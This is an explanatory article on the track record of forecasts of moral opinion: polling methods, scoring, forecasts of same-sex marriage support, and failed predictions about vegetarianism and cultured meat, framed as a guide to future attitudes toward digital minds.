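# How well have changes in moral opinion been forecast, and what does the record imply for attitudes toward digital minds?

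## What is a forecast of moral opinion, and how is it scored?

A forecast of moral opinion predicts in which direction, and how fast, a public will change its mind on a question of right and wrong. In the United States, support for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% of adults in 1996 to 71% in 2022, according to Gallup's *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026), faster than most published models had predicted. The share of vegetarians was 6% in 1999 and 4% in 2023, according to Gallup's *In U.S., 4% Identify as Vegetarian, 1% as Vegan*, although many advocates and investors had expected it to grow.

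For a forecaster, moral opinion is the share of a population that gives a certain answer to a survey question about right and wrong, or about who deserves protection. A forecast can be scored only once its date has passed, and it is then called a resolved forecast. Resolved forecasts on older questions are the best available guide to whether people will come to grant moral standing to digital minds. A digital mind is a computer system capable of subjective experience, meaning that there is something it feels like to be that system. Forecasting attitudes toward digital minds doesn't require settling whether any exist, because surveys measure what people believe, even if they come to believe in digital minds too early or too late.

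### Opinion, behavior and law

What people tell a survey, what they do and what the law says can sit decades apart. Interracial marriage in the United States is a good example. The Supreme Court made it legal nationwide in 1967, in *Loving v. Virginia*. A year later only 20% of Americans approved of it, and approval did not reach a majority until 1997, as Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) shows. Behavior had its own pace again. Livingston and Brown (2017), in *Intermarriage in the U.S. 50 Years After Loving v. Virginia*, used census data to estimate that 3% of newlyweds in 1967 had a spouse of a different race or ethnicity, against 7% in 1980 and 17% in 2015. (The two series don't match exactly. Gallup asks about marriages between Black and white people, while Livingston and Brown also count marriages between Hispanic and non-Hispanic spouses, which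 were 54% of all the intermarried couples in 2015.)

A 1966 forecast that "Americans will accept interracial marriage" would have come true within a year if "accept" referred to the law, and within about three decades if it referred to majority opinion. If it meant that most people would marry across racial lines, the forecast would still be wrong.

Same-sex marriage is now an example in the other direction, with support falling while the law stays the same. Support fell from 71% in 2023 to 65% in May 2026. *Support for same-sex marriage hits lowest point in years* (Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux, 2026) reports that the 2015 Supreme Court ruling legalizing these marriages nationwide is still in force, and that in 2025 the Court turned away an appeal to overturn it. It also reports that there are more than 800,000 married same-sex couples, and that lawmakers in at least 11 states have recently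 introduced legislation calling for a ban.

The distinction also affects the opening comparison, because the same-sex marriage figure measures opinion about what the law should permit, while the vegetarian figure measures what people say they eat, which is much closer to behavior. A poll about diet will miss the opinion of someone who thinks eating meat is wrong but still eats it.

### Direction, speed and end point

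"Support will grow" forecasts only the direction of change. A forecast of speed also needs a rate. Support for same-sex marriage, for example, rose 44 percentage points in 26 years, or about 1.7 points a year. The level at which the movement stops has to be forecast separately. Someone who predicted in 1996 that support for same-sex marriage would rise was right for a quarter of a century, but would so far have been wrong to expect near-unanimity. It's unclear whether 71% was a ceiling or a pause. Approval of interracial marriage kept rising to 94%, but the recent decline in support for same-sex marriage comes mostly from Republicans, whose support dropped from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. That looks more like a partisan divide than saturation.

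Speed is harder to pin down than the long averages suggest. In the Gallup series that Carroll (2007), in *Most Americans Approve of Interracial Marriages*, sets out, approval stood at 48% in 1991, at 48% again in 1994 and at 64% in 1997. A forecaster who took the rate from the first pair of polls would have projected no movement at all. The second pair gives more than five points a year, which would have carried approval past 100% by 2004. (It was 76%.)

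### The surveys that supply the outcomes

A forecast can be scored only if pollsters asked the same question in the same way at the start and end of the period. Few surveys have kept their wording and methods the same for long.

The General Social Survey, which the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago has run since 1972, is the main source for American moral opinion. NORC keeps the wording of old questions the same so that the answers stay comparable, but it has changed how it asks them. Until 2018 interviewers mostly visited people at home. NORC moved the 2021 round to the web because of the pandemic, and the response rate fell from 60% to 17%. The 2022 and 2024 rounds mixed home visits, web questionnaires and some phone calls. NORC's *What's New in 2024* recommends that anyone reporting figures from these three rounds warn that apparent changes in opinion may come from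 the change of method.

In *Exploring Web and Face-to-face Sequential Data Collection Designs*, Wells, Christian and colleagues (2024) used the 2022 round to test how much the survey method affects the answers. They randomly assigned households to get either the web questionnaire or the home visit first, then offered the other method to people who had not responded (in the web-first group, only to a sample of them). Across 177 attitude questions, answers from the first method alone often differed between the two groups, on many questions by more than ten points, and 30% of the differences were statistically significant. After the follow-up answers were added, fewer than 4% of the differences were significant, about what chance would produce.

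That is reassuring about the order of the methods, but it doesn't show that a mixed survey can continue a series that relied on home visits for almost fifty years. *Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey*, a preprint on the 2022 and 2024 rounds, addresses this more directly. On 70% of 143 attitude questions, the in-person and phone answers were closer to the 2016–2018 results than the web answers were. This suggests that some of the apparent change since 2018 comes from people answering differently without an interviewer. The in-person and phone answers aren't necessarily more accurate, though, since opinion may really have moved.

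Gallup interviews about 1,000 adults by phone for its yearly survey of moral issues, which has a margin of error of ±4 percentage points. Its polls are more frequent than the General Social Survey but noisier. The margin for a change between two Gallup polls is nearly 6 points, so the drop in support for same-sex marriage from 68% in 2025 to 65% in 2026 could easily be chance. The drop from 71% in 2023 to 65% in 2026 barely exceeds that margin, but successive results of 71%, 69%, 68% and 65% are harder to attribute to chance.

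Earlier questions in a survey can also affect the answers. Gallup (2026) reports 42% support for same-sex marriage in May 2004, when interviewers had just asked about gay rights and relations, but 33% that March and 32% that July, when they had not. At the average rate of change, support would take more than five years to move nine or ten points. Some of the gap may be noise, since support in polls without the lead-in questions rose from 28% to 39% within six weeks in 2005. Wording seems to have mattered less. In May 2006, Gallup asked half its sample about marriages between "homosexuals" and the other half about marriages between "same-sex couples", and found 39% and 42% support.

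The number of people counted as vegetarian depends on how a poll words its question. Gallup asks people whether they are vegetarian. *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?* (Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman, 2026) describes a Harris poll that asked people which foods they never eat. Someone who identifies as vegetarian but occasionally eats fish would be counted in the Gallup poll but not in the Harris poll. A forecast that uses one question as its baseline and is scored against the other can therefore look badly wrong or very accurate even if nobody has changed their diet.

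For other countries, the usual source is the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since 1981 and has reached more than 120 countries, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. An eighth wave is due to finish in 2026. The seven completed waves provide at most seven readings per country over four decades, which is little data for estimating a trend. Sampling methods also vary. Under the rules in the International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalog, each country should complete at least 1,000 interviews, but those that can't afford full random sampling may fill quotas within small, randomly chosen areas. The related European Values Study has the same break in method as the American survey. In Switzerland, it combined home interviews with a web questionnaire in 2017 and is online only in 2026, according to FORS's *EVS in a nutshell*.

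### Scoring the size of a miss

The simplest forecast is a no-change forecast, which uses today's share as the prediction for the target date. Any method worth using has to beat it. This is hard over short periods, because most opinions barely move in two years and polling error is much larger than the movement that does occur.

The usual score is the mean squared deviation. Take the gap in percentage points between forecast and outcome for each question, square it, and average over all the questions:

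MSD = (1/n) × Σ (forecastᵢ − outcomeᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022), in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*, calculated the no-change forecast's score on 63 moral questions from the General Social Survey. It scored 8.6 from 2016 to 2018, equivalent to a typical miss of about 3 points, and 44.9 from 2010 to 2018, equivalent to nearly 7 points. These figures give a sense of scale for other scores. Even someone who knew the true state of opinion exactly would average a score of about 4, not zero, because of Gallup's margin of error.

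A forecast's score can also suffer because of how or when a survey was done. On the 60 questions that Strimling and colleagues could check in 2021, the no-change forecast scored 32.7 over three years, worse than the 22.9 it scored on their 63 questions over the four years to 2018. They attribute the worse score partly to the survey's switch to the web and partly to the political events of 2020 and 2021, but the data can't fully separate the two effects.

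Forecasts that do predict change need a scale to project on, and percentages are a poor one. Approval of interracial marriage rose by about 1.5 points a year between 1958 and 2013. Extend that straight line and approval passes 100% in 2022. Forecasters therefore tend to work in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share who agree divided by the share who do not:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Here p is the share who agree, as a number between 0 and 1. The formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) converts a log-odds value L back into a share, which always lies between 0 and 100%. A rise of 0.5 in log-odds moves the share from 50% (log-odds 0) to about 62%, but from 10% (log-odds −2.20) to only about 15% (log-odds −1.70). Equal steps in log-odds therefore move the share more in the middle of the scale than near the ends, which fits the common pattern in which opinion moves slowly at first, quickly through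 the middle and slowly again near the top.

A drawback of the log-odds scale is that support rising at a constant rate never levels off below 100%. A forecaster who projects a constant rise is therefore also forecasting the end point, perhaps without noticing.

Gallup's polls on interracial and same-sex marriage show how the scoring works. Suppose a forecaster in 2013 had drawn a straight line in log-odds from 4% approval of interracial marriage in 1958 to 87% in 2013, and extended it to 2021. Suppose another forecaster had done the same in 2022 for same-sex marriage, starting from 1996, and extended the line to 2026.

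| Question | Outcome | No-change forecast | Squared miss | Log-odds trend | Squared miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interracial marriage, 2013 to 2021 | 94% | 87% | 49 | 93.3% | 0.4 |
| Same-sex marriage, 2022 to 2026 | 65% | 71% | 36 | 76.6% | 135 |
| Mean squared deviation | | | 42.5 | | 68 |

The trend forecast was almost exactly right on one question and badly wrong on the other. It scores worse than the no-change forecast because squaring gives large errors more weight. Without squaring, the trend would do slightly better, with an average miss of 6.1 points against 6.5 for no change. Mean squared deviation suits someone who minds one large error more than several small ones. Two questions are far too few to judge a method by, so Strimling and colleagues used dozens.

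They also scored direction, as the share of questions on which opinion moved as predicted. Guessing gets 50%. The no-change forecast can't be scored this way because it doesn't include a direction.

### Age, period and cohort

Some forecasting methods depend on distinguishing age, period and cohort effects. An age effect is a change that comes with growing older, whatever year a person was born. A period effect is a change that reaches people of all ages at about the same time, for instance after a court ruling. A cohort is the people born in the same span of years, and a cohort effect is a lasting difference between cohorts. If opinion differs by cohort, it can shift without anyone changing their mind, as older people die and younger people reach adulthood. This is called cohort replacement. Within-cohort change is the part of a shift that comes from living people changing their minds.

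Gallup's figures by age on interracial marriage give a rough idea of the split. In 1991, 64% of adults under 30 approved, as did 56% of those aged 30 to 49 and 27% of those 50 and older. By 2021, approval among people 50 and older was 91%. Nearly all of them had been adults in 1991, when no age group was above 64%. So even if they had all belonged to the most approving group, about 27 points of the rise would have to come from people who changed their minds (immigration and uneven death rates could shift this a little). The figures can't fully separate the effects of age, survey year and birth year, because birth year is the survey year minus age, so any two of these determine the third.

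## Did forecasters underestimate how fast same-sex marriage would be accepted?

American support for same-sex marriage grew slowly at first and then much faster. Gallup found 27% in favor in 1996, 40% in 2009 and 71% in 2022, so the average gain rose from 1 point a year in the first 13 years to 2.4 points a year in the next 13. The first majority appeared in May 2011, at 53%, although a poll that December found 48%. To predict the rise to 71%, a forecaster in 2009 would have had to expect the pace to more than double.

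Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the polling site FiveThirtyEight, made the best-documented attempt to forecast acceptance of same-sex marriage. He published a model in 2009, revised it several times up to 2013, and judged his forecasts in 2015.

### The 2009 model

In April 2009 the Iowa Supreme Court ruled that the state's constitution protected same-sex marriage, and opponents were bound to try to amend it. To estimate how such a vote would go, Silver (2009), in *Computer model predicts Hawaii gay marriage ban loses support in 2010*, took 30 state votes on constitutional bans and looked for whatever best explained each ban's share of the vote. Three variables were enough:

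- the year of the vote
- the share of the state's adults who told Gallup that religion was an important part of their daily lives
- the share of white evangelicals in the state

Together they accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Race, education and party registration added nothing once religiosity was in the model. For California's 2008 ban, Proposition 8, the model gave 52.1%, almost exactly the real result. (That isn't much of a test, since the California vote was one of the 30.)

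Silver's forecast comes from the first variable. Support for bans was falling by slightly less than 2 points a year, so he could estimate when each state would first reject one. In Iowa, he projected that a ban would pass with 56.0% of the vote in 2009 and 50.4% in 2012, but fail from 2013 on. He also projected that 11 states would reject a ban if they voted in 2009, and that five more would do so in 2010. *Gay marriage trends in the US*, a post on kottke.org, lists some of the later dates: Utah in 2013, Kansas in 2015, Texas in 2018 and Mississippi in 2024.

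The model behind these tipping years covers only whether a new ban would pass, as Box Turtle Bulletin (2009) pointed out. Thirty states already had bans in their constitutions, and the model doesn't cover repeal. A tipping year also doesn't mark when most people come to favor same-sex marriage. In late 2009 Silver noted that 54% of Americans opposed an amendment to ban gay marriage, while a small majority or large plurality still opposed gay marriage itself, according to The New Civil Rights Movement's *FiveThirtyEight*.

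### Maine, and the other tipping years

The first test came that November in Maine, and Silver had been too optimistic. Maine was on his list for 2009, and before the vote he gave its ban a 70% chance of failing. The ban passed with 53% of the vote (The Advocate, 2009). One missed forecast at 70% proves little, as Silver himself first responded. He also wondered whether some voters had hidden their opposition from pollsters, and compared this to the "Bradley effect", named after Tom Bradley, the Black mayor of Los Angeles who did well in the polls for governor of California in 1982 but lost.

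Like Maine, four other states on the early list lagged. *Trends in Public Support for Marriage for Same-sex Couples by State* (Flores and Barclay 2015) names 12 states where a majority supported same-sex marriage in 2012. All 12 were among the 16 where Silver expected a majority to oppose a marriage ban by 2010. The other four (Alaska, Montana, Nevada and New Hampshire) still had no majority for same-sex marriage in 2012. Some of that gap must come from people who opposed a ban without favoring same-sex marriage. Still, nothing in the first three years suggests that the model's dates were too late.

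For the later dates, the best check is PRRI's state polls, which show the share of people who favored letting same-sex couples marry. PRRI is a research institute that interviews enough Americans each year to publish figures for every state.

| State | First year voters would reject a ban, according to Silver | Support in 2017 | Support in 2021 | Support in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iowa | 2013 | 59% | 72% | 58% |
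| Utah | 2013 | 54% | 56% | 60% |
| Kansas | 2015 | 57% | 58% | 65% |
| Texas | 2018 | 55% | 62% | 59% |
| Mississippi | 2024 | 42% | 44% | 47% |

Iowa, Kansas and Texas fit the forecast well enough. Texas reached majority support at least a year before its forecast date, and Flores and Barclay estimated that support in Iowa was already above 55% in 2014. The forecast was clearly wrong about Utah, which should have had a majority by 2014 but where Flores and Barclay estimated support at only 35% to 40%. A likely reason is that the model gave extra weight to white evangelicals, while Utah's religious conservatives are mostly Latter-day Saints.

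It is unclear whether the 2024 date was right for Mississippi. Why Marriage Matters' *A majority of people in every single state support marriage equality* (2025), an advocacy group's summary of a March 2025 PRRI report, would make it right. PRRI's next survey, described in *Mapping Support for LGBTQ Rights Across the 50 States* (2026), found 47% support in the state. That survey had about 22,000 respondents nationwide, so a state with 1% of the population would contribute only a couple of hundred. Small samples are probably also why support in Iowa appears to swing from 59% to 72% and back to 58%.

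### The revisions of 2011 to 2013

By 2011 Silver had data from 34 ballot measures. He couldn't tell whether support for same-sex marriage was rising steadily or speeding up, so he published a forecast for each case. EDGE Media Network's *Analyst* describes four scenarios, because he also separated bans on marriage alone from bans that included civil unions. *Beyond NY* (2011) gives a margin of error of about 8 points either way, which is too wide to call a close contest.

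Five states voted on same-sex marriage in 2012. The steady version of Silver's forecast put the average vote for same-sex marriage at 48.8% and the accelerating version put it at 53.6%, as Box Turtle Bulletin (2013) reports from Silver's own review. The actual average was 50.1%, so the steady version was 1.3 points too low and the accelerating version 3.5 points too high. Some states had larger errors, which partly cancelled out in the average because both versions were too low in Maryland and Minnesota and too high in Maine, North Carolina and Washington.

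Silver learned from this and assumed that support would rise steadily from then on. His March 2013 model added 1.5 points a year nationally, a figure quoted in *Projecting the future* (Miller, 2013). He used the model to forecast that voters in 32 states would approve same-sex marriage by 2016, and in 44 states, including Texas and Oklahoma, by 2020.

Silver forecast that same-sex marriage would be able to win a vote in 44 states by 2020. PRRI found majority support in that many states by 2017, and in 46 by 2021. But Silver assumed that same-sex marriage would do somewhat worse at the ballot box than in polls of all adults. If the difference is five points, support in a state's poll must exceed 55% for same-sex marriage to win a vote there. By that standard, 33 states pass in 2017 and 44 in 2021, almost exactly what he forecast for 2016 and 2020. The five points are arbitrary, and a smaller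 allowance would make his forecast look slower, but they show that a modest gap between polls and votes is enough to remove the apparent error.

The model in *The Future of Marriage Equality* (2013) also did not tend to underestimate support in votes that had already taken place. The paper compares the model's figures for 2012 with the results in the four states where supporters won. The model was too high by 2.6 points in Maryland, 2.0 in Washington and 1.1 in Minnesota, and too low by 0.4 in Maine.

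Most of the state forecasts were never tested directly, because courts legalized same-sex marriage before voters did. Flores and Barclay counted 26 states where court rulings had legalized it by April 2015, and 11 where legislators or voters had.

### State projections for 2014 and 2016

Flores and Barclay forecast opinion itself, which avoids the problem of hypothetical votes. Because few states had reliable polls of their own, Flores and Barclay estimated state opinion from national surveys. They pooled the surveys for each year and estimated how support varied with age, sex, race, education and place, using the Republican share of the last presidential vote to better estimate the differences between states. They divided each state's population into 64 demographic groups and averaged the groups' estimated support, weighting each group by its size in the census. They then fitted a trend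 to each state's estimates and extended it into the future.

Their first forecast, published in 2013, was far too low. They expected 20 states to have majority support by the end of 2014, up from 12 in 2012, but they later estimated that 36 did. This is the clearest case on record of forecasters underestimating support at the state level, though the size of the error depends on which estimate of the outcome is used. PRRI's *Attitudes on Same-sex Marriage in Every State* counted 29 states with majorities shortly before the Supreme Court heard the case in 2015. Counting states also magnifies small errors, since a rise of a few points can move many states past 50% at once.

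There is some reason to prefer the lower count. Flores and Barclay's estimates imply that support in the average state rose 6.2 points a year between 2012 and 2014. Gallup's national figure rose from 50% to 55% over the same period, or 2.5 points a year. An average of states gives Wyoming as much weight as California, but that is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

For their 2015 forecast they switched to curves that allowed the rise to speed up, which fitted the past better than straight lines in every state except Connecticut. They projected that by 2016, 38 states would have majority support, six more would be within 5 points of it, and no state would be below 40%. PRRI's 2017 table has 44 majorities and a minimum of 41%, in Alabama. The match is close in the four states whose bans were before the Supreme Court:

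| State | Projected for 2016 | PRRI's figure for 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | 60% | 63% |
| Ohio | 57% | 61% |
| Kentucky | 48% | 51% |
| Tennessee | 45% | 46% |

The average gap is under 3 points, and Gallup's national figure rose by 3 points between 2016 and 2017, so the extra year accounts for most of the gap. The projections were less accurate at the top of the range, where they reached 85%. The highest state figure in PRRI's 2016 survey was 74%, according to Equaldex's *Full Survey Results*.

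It is less clear whether acceleration was the right assumption for the country as a whole. A national projection from March 2014, quoted by Daily Kos, put support for same-sex marriage in 2016 at just over 56% if it grew in a straight line and about 5 points higher if growth accelerated. Gallup's 2016 figure of 61% matched the accelerating projection. But support in PRRI's national series rose from 53% in 2015 to 61% in 2017, which would put 2016 nearer the straight-line projection.

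### Silver's verdict, checked against the national polls

The day the Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015, Silver wrote in *Change Doesn't Usually Come This Fast* (2015) that his forecasts from 2009, 2011 and 2012 had once looked remarkably optimistic but "now seem too conservative". His models had assumed that support would grow by less than 2 percentage points a year, but it had grown by about 2.5 points a year since 2004. He thought generational turnover explained part of the growth, but that people changing their minds probably explained more.

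To show how much this mattered, the table applies Silver's two published rates to Gallup's polls. One projection starts from 40% in May 2009 and adds 1.9 points a year, and the other starts from 53% in May 2013 and adds 1.5 points a year. Silver never made these exact forecasts, and the 2009 rate comes from votes rather than polls.

| Year | Gallup | At the 2009 rate | At the 2013 rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
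| 2012 | 50% | 45.7% | |
| 2015 | 60% | 51.4% | 56.0% |
| 2020 | 67% | 60.9% | 63.5% |
| 2022 | 71% | 64.7% | 66.5% |
| 2026 | 65% | 72.3% | 72.5% |

Silver's verdict holds through 2022. The projection from 2009 is 4 to 9 points too low over that period, and the one from 2013 is about 4 points too low. The first gap is partly due to a low starting poll, since Gallup found higher support in both 2007 (46%) and 2010 (44%) than in 2009. By 2026 both projections are more than 7 points too high, but they are still closer than a forecast of no change, which would be off by 25 points from 2009 and 12 points from 2013.

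It's odd, then, that Silver called his forecasts for state ballots too conservative. That description fits the national polls much better than the ballots he was trying to forecast. In the votes that took place, his forecast for Maine was too optimistic, and the better of his two 2011 versions was only 1.3 points too low.

### Expectations in the 1990s

Earlier forecasts were not based on models, and they disagree about the speed of change. The writer Jonathan Rauch began arguing for same-sex marriage in 1996 and assumed he was writing for a future generation. In *Here's How 9 Predictions About Gay Marriage Turned Out*, written after the 2015 ruling, he lists "Gay marriage will take decades, if it ever happens at all" among his failed predictions and says he was wrong about the pace "by an order of magnitude". This overstates his error, since nationwide legalization came 19 years after his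 first article. The bigger surprise was that Massachusetts allowed same-sex marriages in 2004, only eight years after that article.

The general public seems to have done better. In a 1998 poll by Gallup and *USA Today*, about 74% of Americans expected gay marriage to be legal and commonplace by 2025. Only about a third wanted it to be legal at the time (Gallup found 35% in February 1999), so a large share of its opponents must have expected it to become legal anyway.

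How much credit the public deserves depends on what else it expected. Evans and Saad's *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results* reports that majorities in the same poll correctly expected a Black president (69%) and a deadly new disease (76%). But majorities also wrongly expected a woman president (66%), routine life spans of 100 years (61%) and cures for AIDS (60%) and cancer (59%). Respondents didn't say yes to everything, since only 29% expected ordinary people to travel in space. But they expected many large changes, and anyone who does that will get some right.

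The question was also easy to get right, because "by 2025" allowed 27 years and the ruling came after 17. Someone who expected legalization in 2004 would have given the same answer as someone who expected it in 2024. The question was about law and behavior, so a respondent could also say yes because they expected judges to overrule the public. The poll is good evidence that ordinary Americans foresaw the direction of change, but it doesn't measure how fast they expected opinion to move.

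### Who forecast the halt?

Support for same-sex marriage stopped rising after 2022, in Gallup's polls mainly because Republican support fell from 55% to 37%. *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Republican support was 22% in 2004 and had already fallen back to 41% by 2025. In May 2026, support among Democrats was 87%, the same as in 2022. Among independents it was 67%, six points lower than in 2022, but Gallup had measured it at 76% a year earlier, so some of the decline may be noise.

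Like Gallup's polls, PRRI's show that national support has stopped rising and has slipped, from 69% in 2022 to 65% in 2025, but they don't show the collapse in Republican support that Gallup found. *Despite Partisan Rancor, Americans Broadly Support LGBTQ Rights* (Jones, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) reported 51% support among Republicans in 2020, and PRRI still found 49% in 2025, eight points more than Gallup found that year.

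None of the models above could have predicted this halt, because Silver's lines and Flores and Barclay's curves only go up. Silver's commentary was only slightly more open to one. In 2013 he wrote that it might take a religious revival among the youngest Americans to reverse the trend, a remark quoted in The Daily Beast's *Nate Silver Predicts Gay Marriage Will Have Majority Support in 44 States* (2013). In PRRI's surveys, support among adults under 30 slipped from 71% in 2015 to 67% in 2025, with most of the decline among young independents. Adults under 30 are still more supportive than people over 65, at 61%, but the gap has shrunk from 30 points to 6.

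The best warning came from the journalist Nate Cohn, then at *The New Republic*, whom The Daily Beast quotes alongside Silver. Cohn thought that support might plateau once most non-evangelicals had come around, unless evangelicals began to change their minds faster. They didn't. Support among white evangelical Protestants was 43% in 2020 and 37% in 2025, in PRRI's surveys. Cohn's picture was wrong in other ways, since he imagined much of the South holding out, and by 2025 only Mississippi and Arkansas lacked a majority. He also gave no date, level or probability, so his warning can't be scored like Silver's numbers. (A reader commenting on Miller's post in 2013 did name a level. He guessed that support would hit a ceiling at 75% or 80%.)

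Rauch had for years predicted a fierce backlash if the Supreme Court imposed same-sex marriage on the whole country. By 2015 he thought the prediction no longer held. Support kept rising for seven years after the ruling, which is hard to reconcile with a backlash against it. But in 2025 the Southern Baptist Convention called for reversing the ruling, and Idaho's House of Representatives has passed a resolution asking the Court to do so, as Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux report. Rauch may have given up his forecast too early, but a decline that starts seven years after the ruling needs some other cause.

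### What forecasters underpredicted

Support for same-sex marriage rose faster than forecast if we measure national opinion through 2022. Silver's rates were 4 to 6 points too low by that measure. Flores and Barclay's 2013 state forecast was off by 9 to 16 states, but the later state projections were roughly right.

For votes, the claim is weak. Silver's errors at the ballot box went in both directions and were mostly small.

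People like Rauch, who knew the politics of the 1990s well and expected a much longer fight, largely did underestimate how fast same-sex marriage would become legal, but the public in 1998 did not. Silver's model estimated the year in which each state's voters would reject a ban on same-sex marriage. Those years don't belong in this comparison, because he never offered them as forecasts of legalization. Same-sex couples in Mississippi, for example, gained the right to marry in 2015, nine years before the model predicted that the state's voters would reject a ban.

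Since 2022, support for same-sex marriage has fallen short of its earlier trend. A forecaster who corrected for Silver's caution by using the faster pace of 2009 to 2022 would have expected support to pass 80% by 2026, an overestimate of more than 15 points.

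## Did forecasters overestimate the spread of vegetarianism?

People have predicted the end of meat-eating since at least the 1850s, and so far they have been wrong. Some expected people to care more about animals, some expected people to change their diets, and some expected a new technology to replace meat whether or not anyone cared. Many forecasters combined all three predictions, which have fared very differently.

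### Nineteenth-century predictions

The American writer Henry David Thoreau made one of the best-known early predictions. In *Walden* (1854) he had "no doubt" that humanity would "leave off eating animals" as it improved, just as "savage tribes" had stopped eating each other. The English campaigner Henry Salt, in *A Plea for Vegetarianism* (1886), put Thoreau's sentence at the front of his book and made a similar prediction. He expected "future and wiser generations" to look back on flesh-eating with amazement, as a relic of barbarism. (The essay had first appeared in a magazine in 1883.)

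Salt's argument was partly about money. Meat cost far more than grain and vegetables, so he thought thrift alone gave people a good reason to stop buying it.

Neither man gave a date by which his forecast would have failed if people still ate meat. Salt also made a version that is even harder to refute. *Vegetarianism*, a page on a website about his life, quotes him predicting that people would give up meat to the extent that they became truly "humanised", so anyone who still eats meat can be counted as not yet humanised.

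### Diets since 1999

Gallup has asked Americans whether they consider themselves vegetarian five times since 1999, and added a question about veganism in 2012. These are the results in Gallup's trend table:

| Year | Vegetarian | Vegan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1999 | 6% | |
| 2001 | 6% | |
| 2012 | 5% | 2% |
| 2018 | 5% | 3% |
| 2023 | 4% | 1% |

Gallup's figure for vegetarians fell from 6% in 1999 to 4% in 2023, so a 1999 forecast of no change would have been 2 points too high, and a forecast of any growth would have missed by more. A fall of that size is at the edge of what chance could produce, and Gallup suggests only that there may have been a slight decline. The vegan figures are even noisier. In 2012, 7% of respondents had no opinion on whether they were vegan, which may mean that some didn't know the word.

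The share of vegetarians stayed flat even though it was getting easier to be one. Gallup noted that the number of vegetarians had not risen as meat substitutes were becoming a staple of fast-food menus.

Hankins (2026), in *The Aspirational Plate*, used 837 nationally representative sources from 58 countries to study the gap between calling oneself vegetarian and eating like one. Because of that gap, a forecast about animals killed or meat sold needs a measure other than how many people call themselves vegetarian. The US Department of Agriculture estimates that the supply of red meat and poultry was about 225 pounds per person in 2024, roughly the same as in 2019.

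Germany has moved further than the United States. The agriculture ministry's surveys found 5% vegetarians and 1% vegans in 2020, and 8% and 2% in 2024. Meat consumption fell from about 60 kilograms per person in 2018 to about 53 in 2024, so a forecast of a modest decline would have been right. The change is still much smaller than what Thoreau and Salt had in mind. About nine in ten Germans eat meat, and most of the decline must come from people eating less meat rather than giving it up.

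### The market forecasts of 2019

Two forecasts from 2019 gave numbers and dates. In *How Will Cultured Meat and Meat Alternatives Disrupt the Agricultural and Food Industry?*, the consultancy A.T. Kearney forecast that slaughtered animals would supply 90% of the world meat market by value in 2025, 72% in 2030, 55% in 2035 and 40% in 2040. Plant-based imitations of meat would supply the other 10% in 2025. Cultured meat, which companies grow from animal cells in tanks, would then take 10% by 2030 and 35% by 2040. Carsten Gerhardt, a partner at the firm, called this "the end of meat production as we know it" (quoted in yumda's *Animal meat disappears from the shelves*).

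Kearney's forecast for 2025 was far too high. It expected plant-based meat to make up 10% of a $1,200 billion market, or $120 billion. The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat, put worldwide retail sales of plant-based meat at about $6 billion in 2024. That figure excludes restaurant sales, which can't plausibly account for a twentyfold gap.

Kearney's own numbers should have raised doubts at the time. The report put sales of plant-based alternatives at $4.6 billion in 2018 and expected growth of 20% to 30% a year. Even at 30%, sales in 2025 would have been about $29 billion, or 2.4% of the market. Reaching $120 billion would have taken growth of almost 60% a year for seven years.

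In the United States, retail sales of plant-based meat rose to about $1.4 billion in 2020 but had slipped to about $1.2 billion by 2024, according to the Good Food Institute. In November 2026, Starbucks dropped its sandwich made with Impossible Foods' plant-based meat (Protein Report, *Ivy Farm wins UK approval for cell-cultured Wagyu pet food*, 2026).

The think tank RethinkX made a bolder forecast in *Rethinking Food and Agriculture 2020-2030* (Tubb and Seba 2019). It predicted that by 2030 the number of cows in the United States would fall by 50% and demand for cow products by 70%, leaving the cattle industry all but bankrupt. The forecast was based mainly on precision fermentation, in which engineered microbes produce animal proteins such as those in milk. RethinkX expected these proteins to become as cheap as those from animals between 2021 and 2023, and demand to shift rapidly after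 that, as it had to solar panels and mobile phones.

This forecast has four years left, but it is badly behind. The Department of Agriculture counted about 95 million cattle at the start of 2019 and 87 million at the start of 2025. For the herd to halve by 2030, it would have to lose another 39 million animals in five years. Ranchers were selling animals because of drought and high costs, and beef prices reached record highs. A collapse in demand should have pushed prices down, so the decline so far isn't evidence for the theory. Tubb and Seba allowed that the timing might shift by "a handful of years", and they called their cost curves a first pass based on limited data. If "a handful" means five, the forecast can't be fully judged until 2035.

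Tubb and Seba described the change as "driven by economics", so their forecast could come true without anyone caring more about animals. Gerhardt cited both new technology and a change in people's diets and concerns. EcoWatch's *Most Meat Will Be Plant-Based or Lab-Grown in 20 Years, Analysts Predict* quotes him as saying that passionate meat-eaters could switch to cultured meat and keep the same diet, and that the shift toward vegetarian, vegan and "flexitarian" (mostly vegetarian) lifestyles was "undeniable". The second claim was doubtful when he made it, because Gallup had found no growth in vegetarianism over the previous two decades.

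### 273 predictions about cultured meat

In 1931, Winston Churchill predicted that people would escape "the absurdity of growing a whole chicken" by growing the breast or wing separately (quoted in Flynn 2026, *Sunday Edition*). His essay was called "Fifty Years Hence", so the prediction was due in 1981. Cultured meat first went on sale in December 2020, when a restaurant in Singapore served a chicken nugget, about 70% cultured, for 23 Singapore dollars (about $17). Eat Just, which made the nugget, sold it at a loss.

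The fullest count of such predictions is *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* (2021), by Neil Dullaghan of the think tank Rethink Priorities. He started with 186 predictions that journalists at *Mother Jones* had collected, mostly from cultured-meat companies and a few researchers. He added 11 from the group Animal Charity Evaluators and 76 that he found himself, for a total of 273. Of the 84 that had resolved, nine were right and 75 were wrong.

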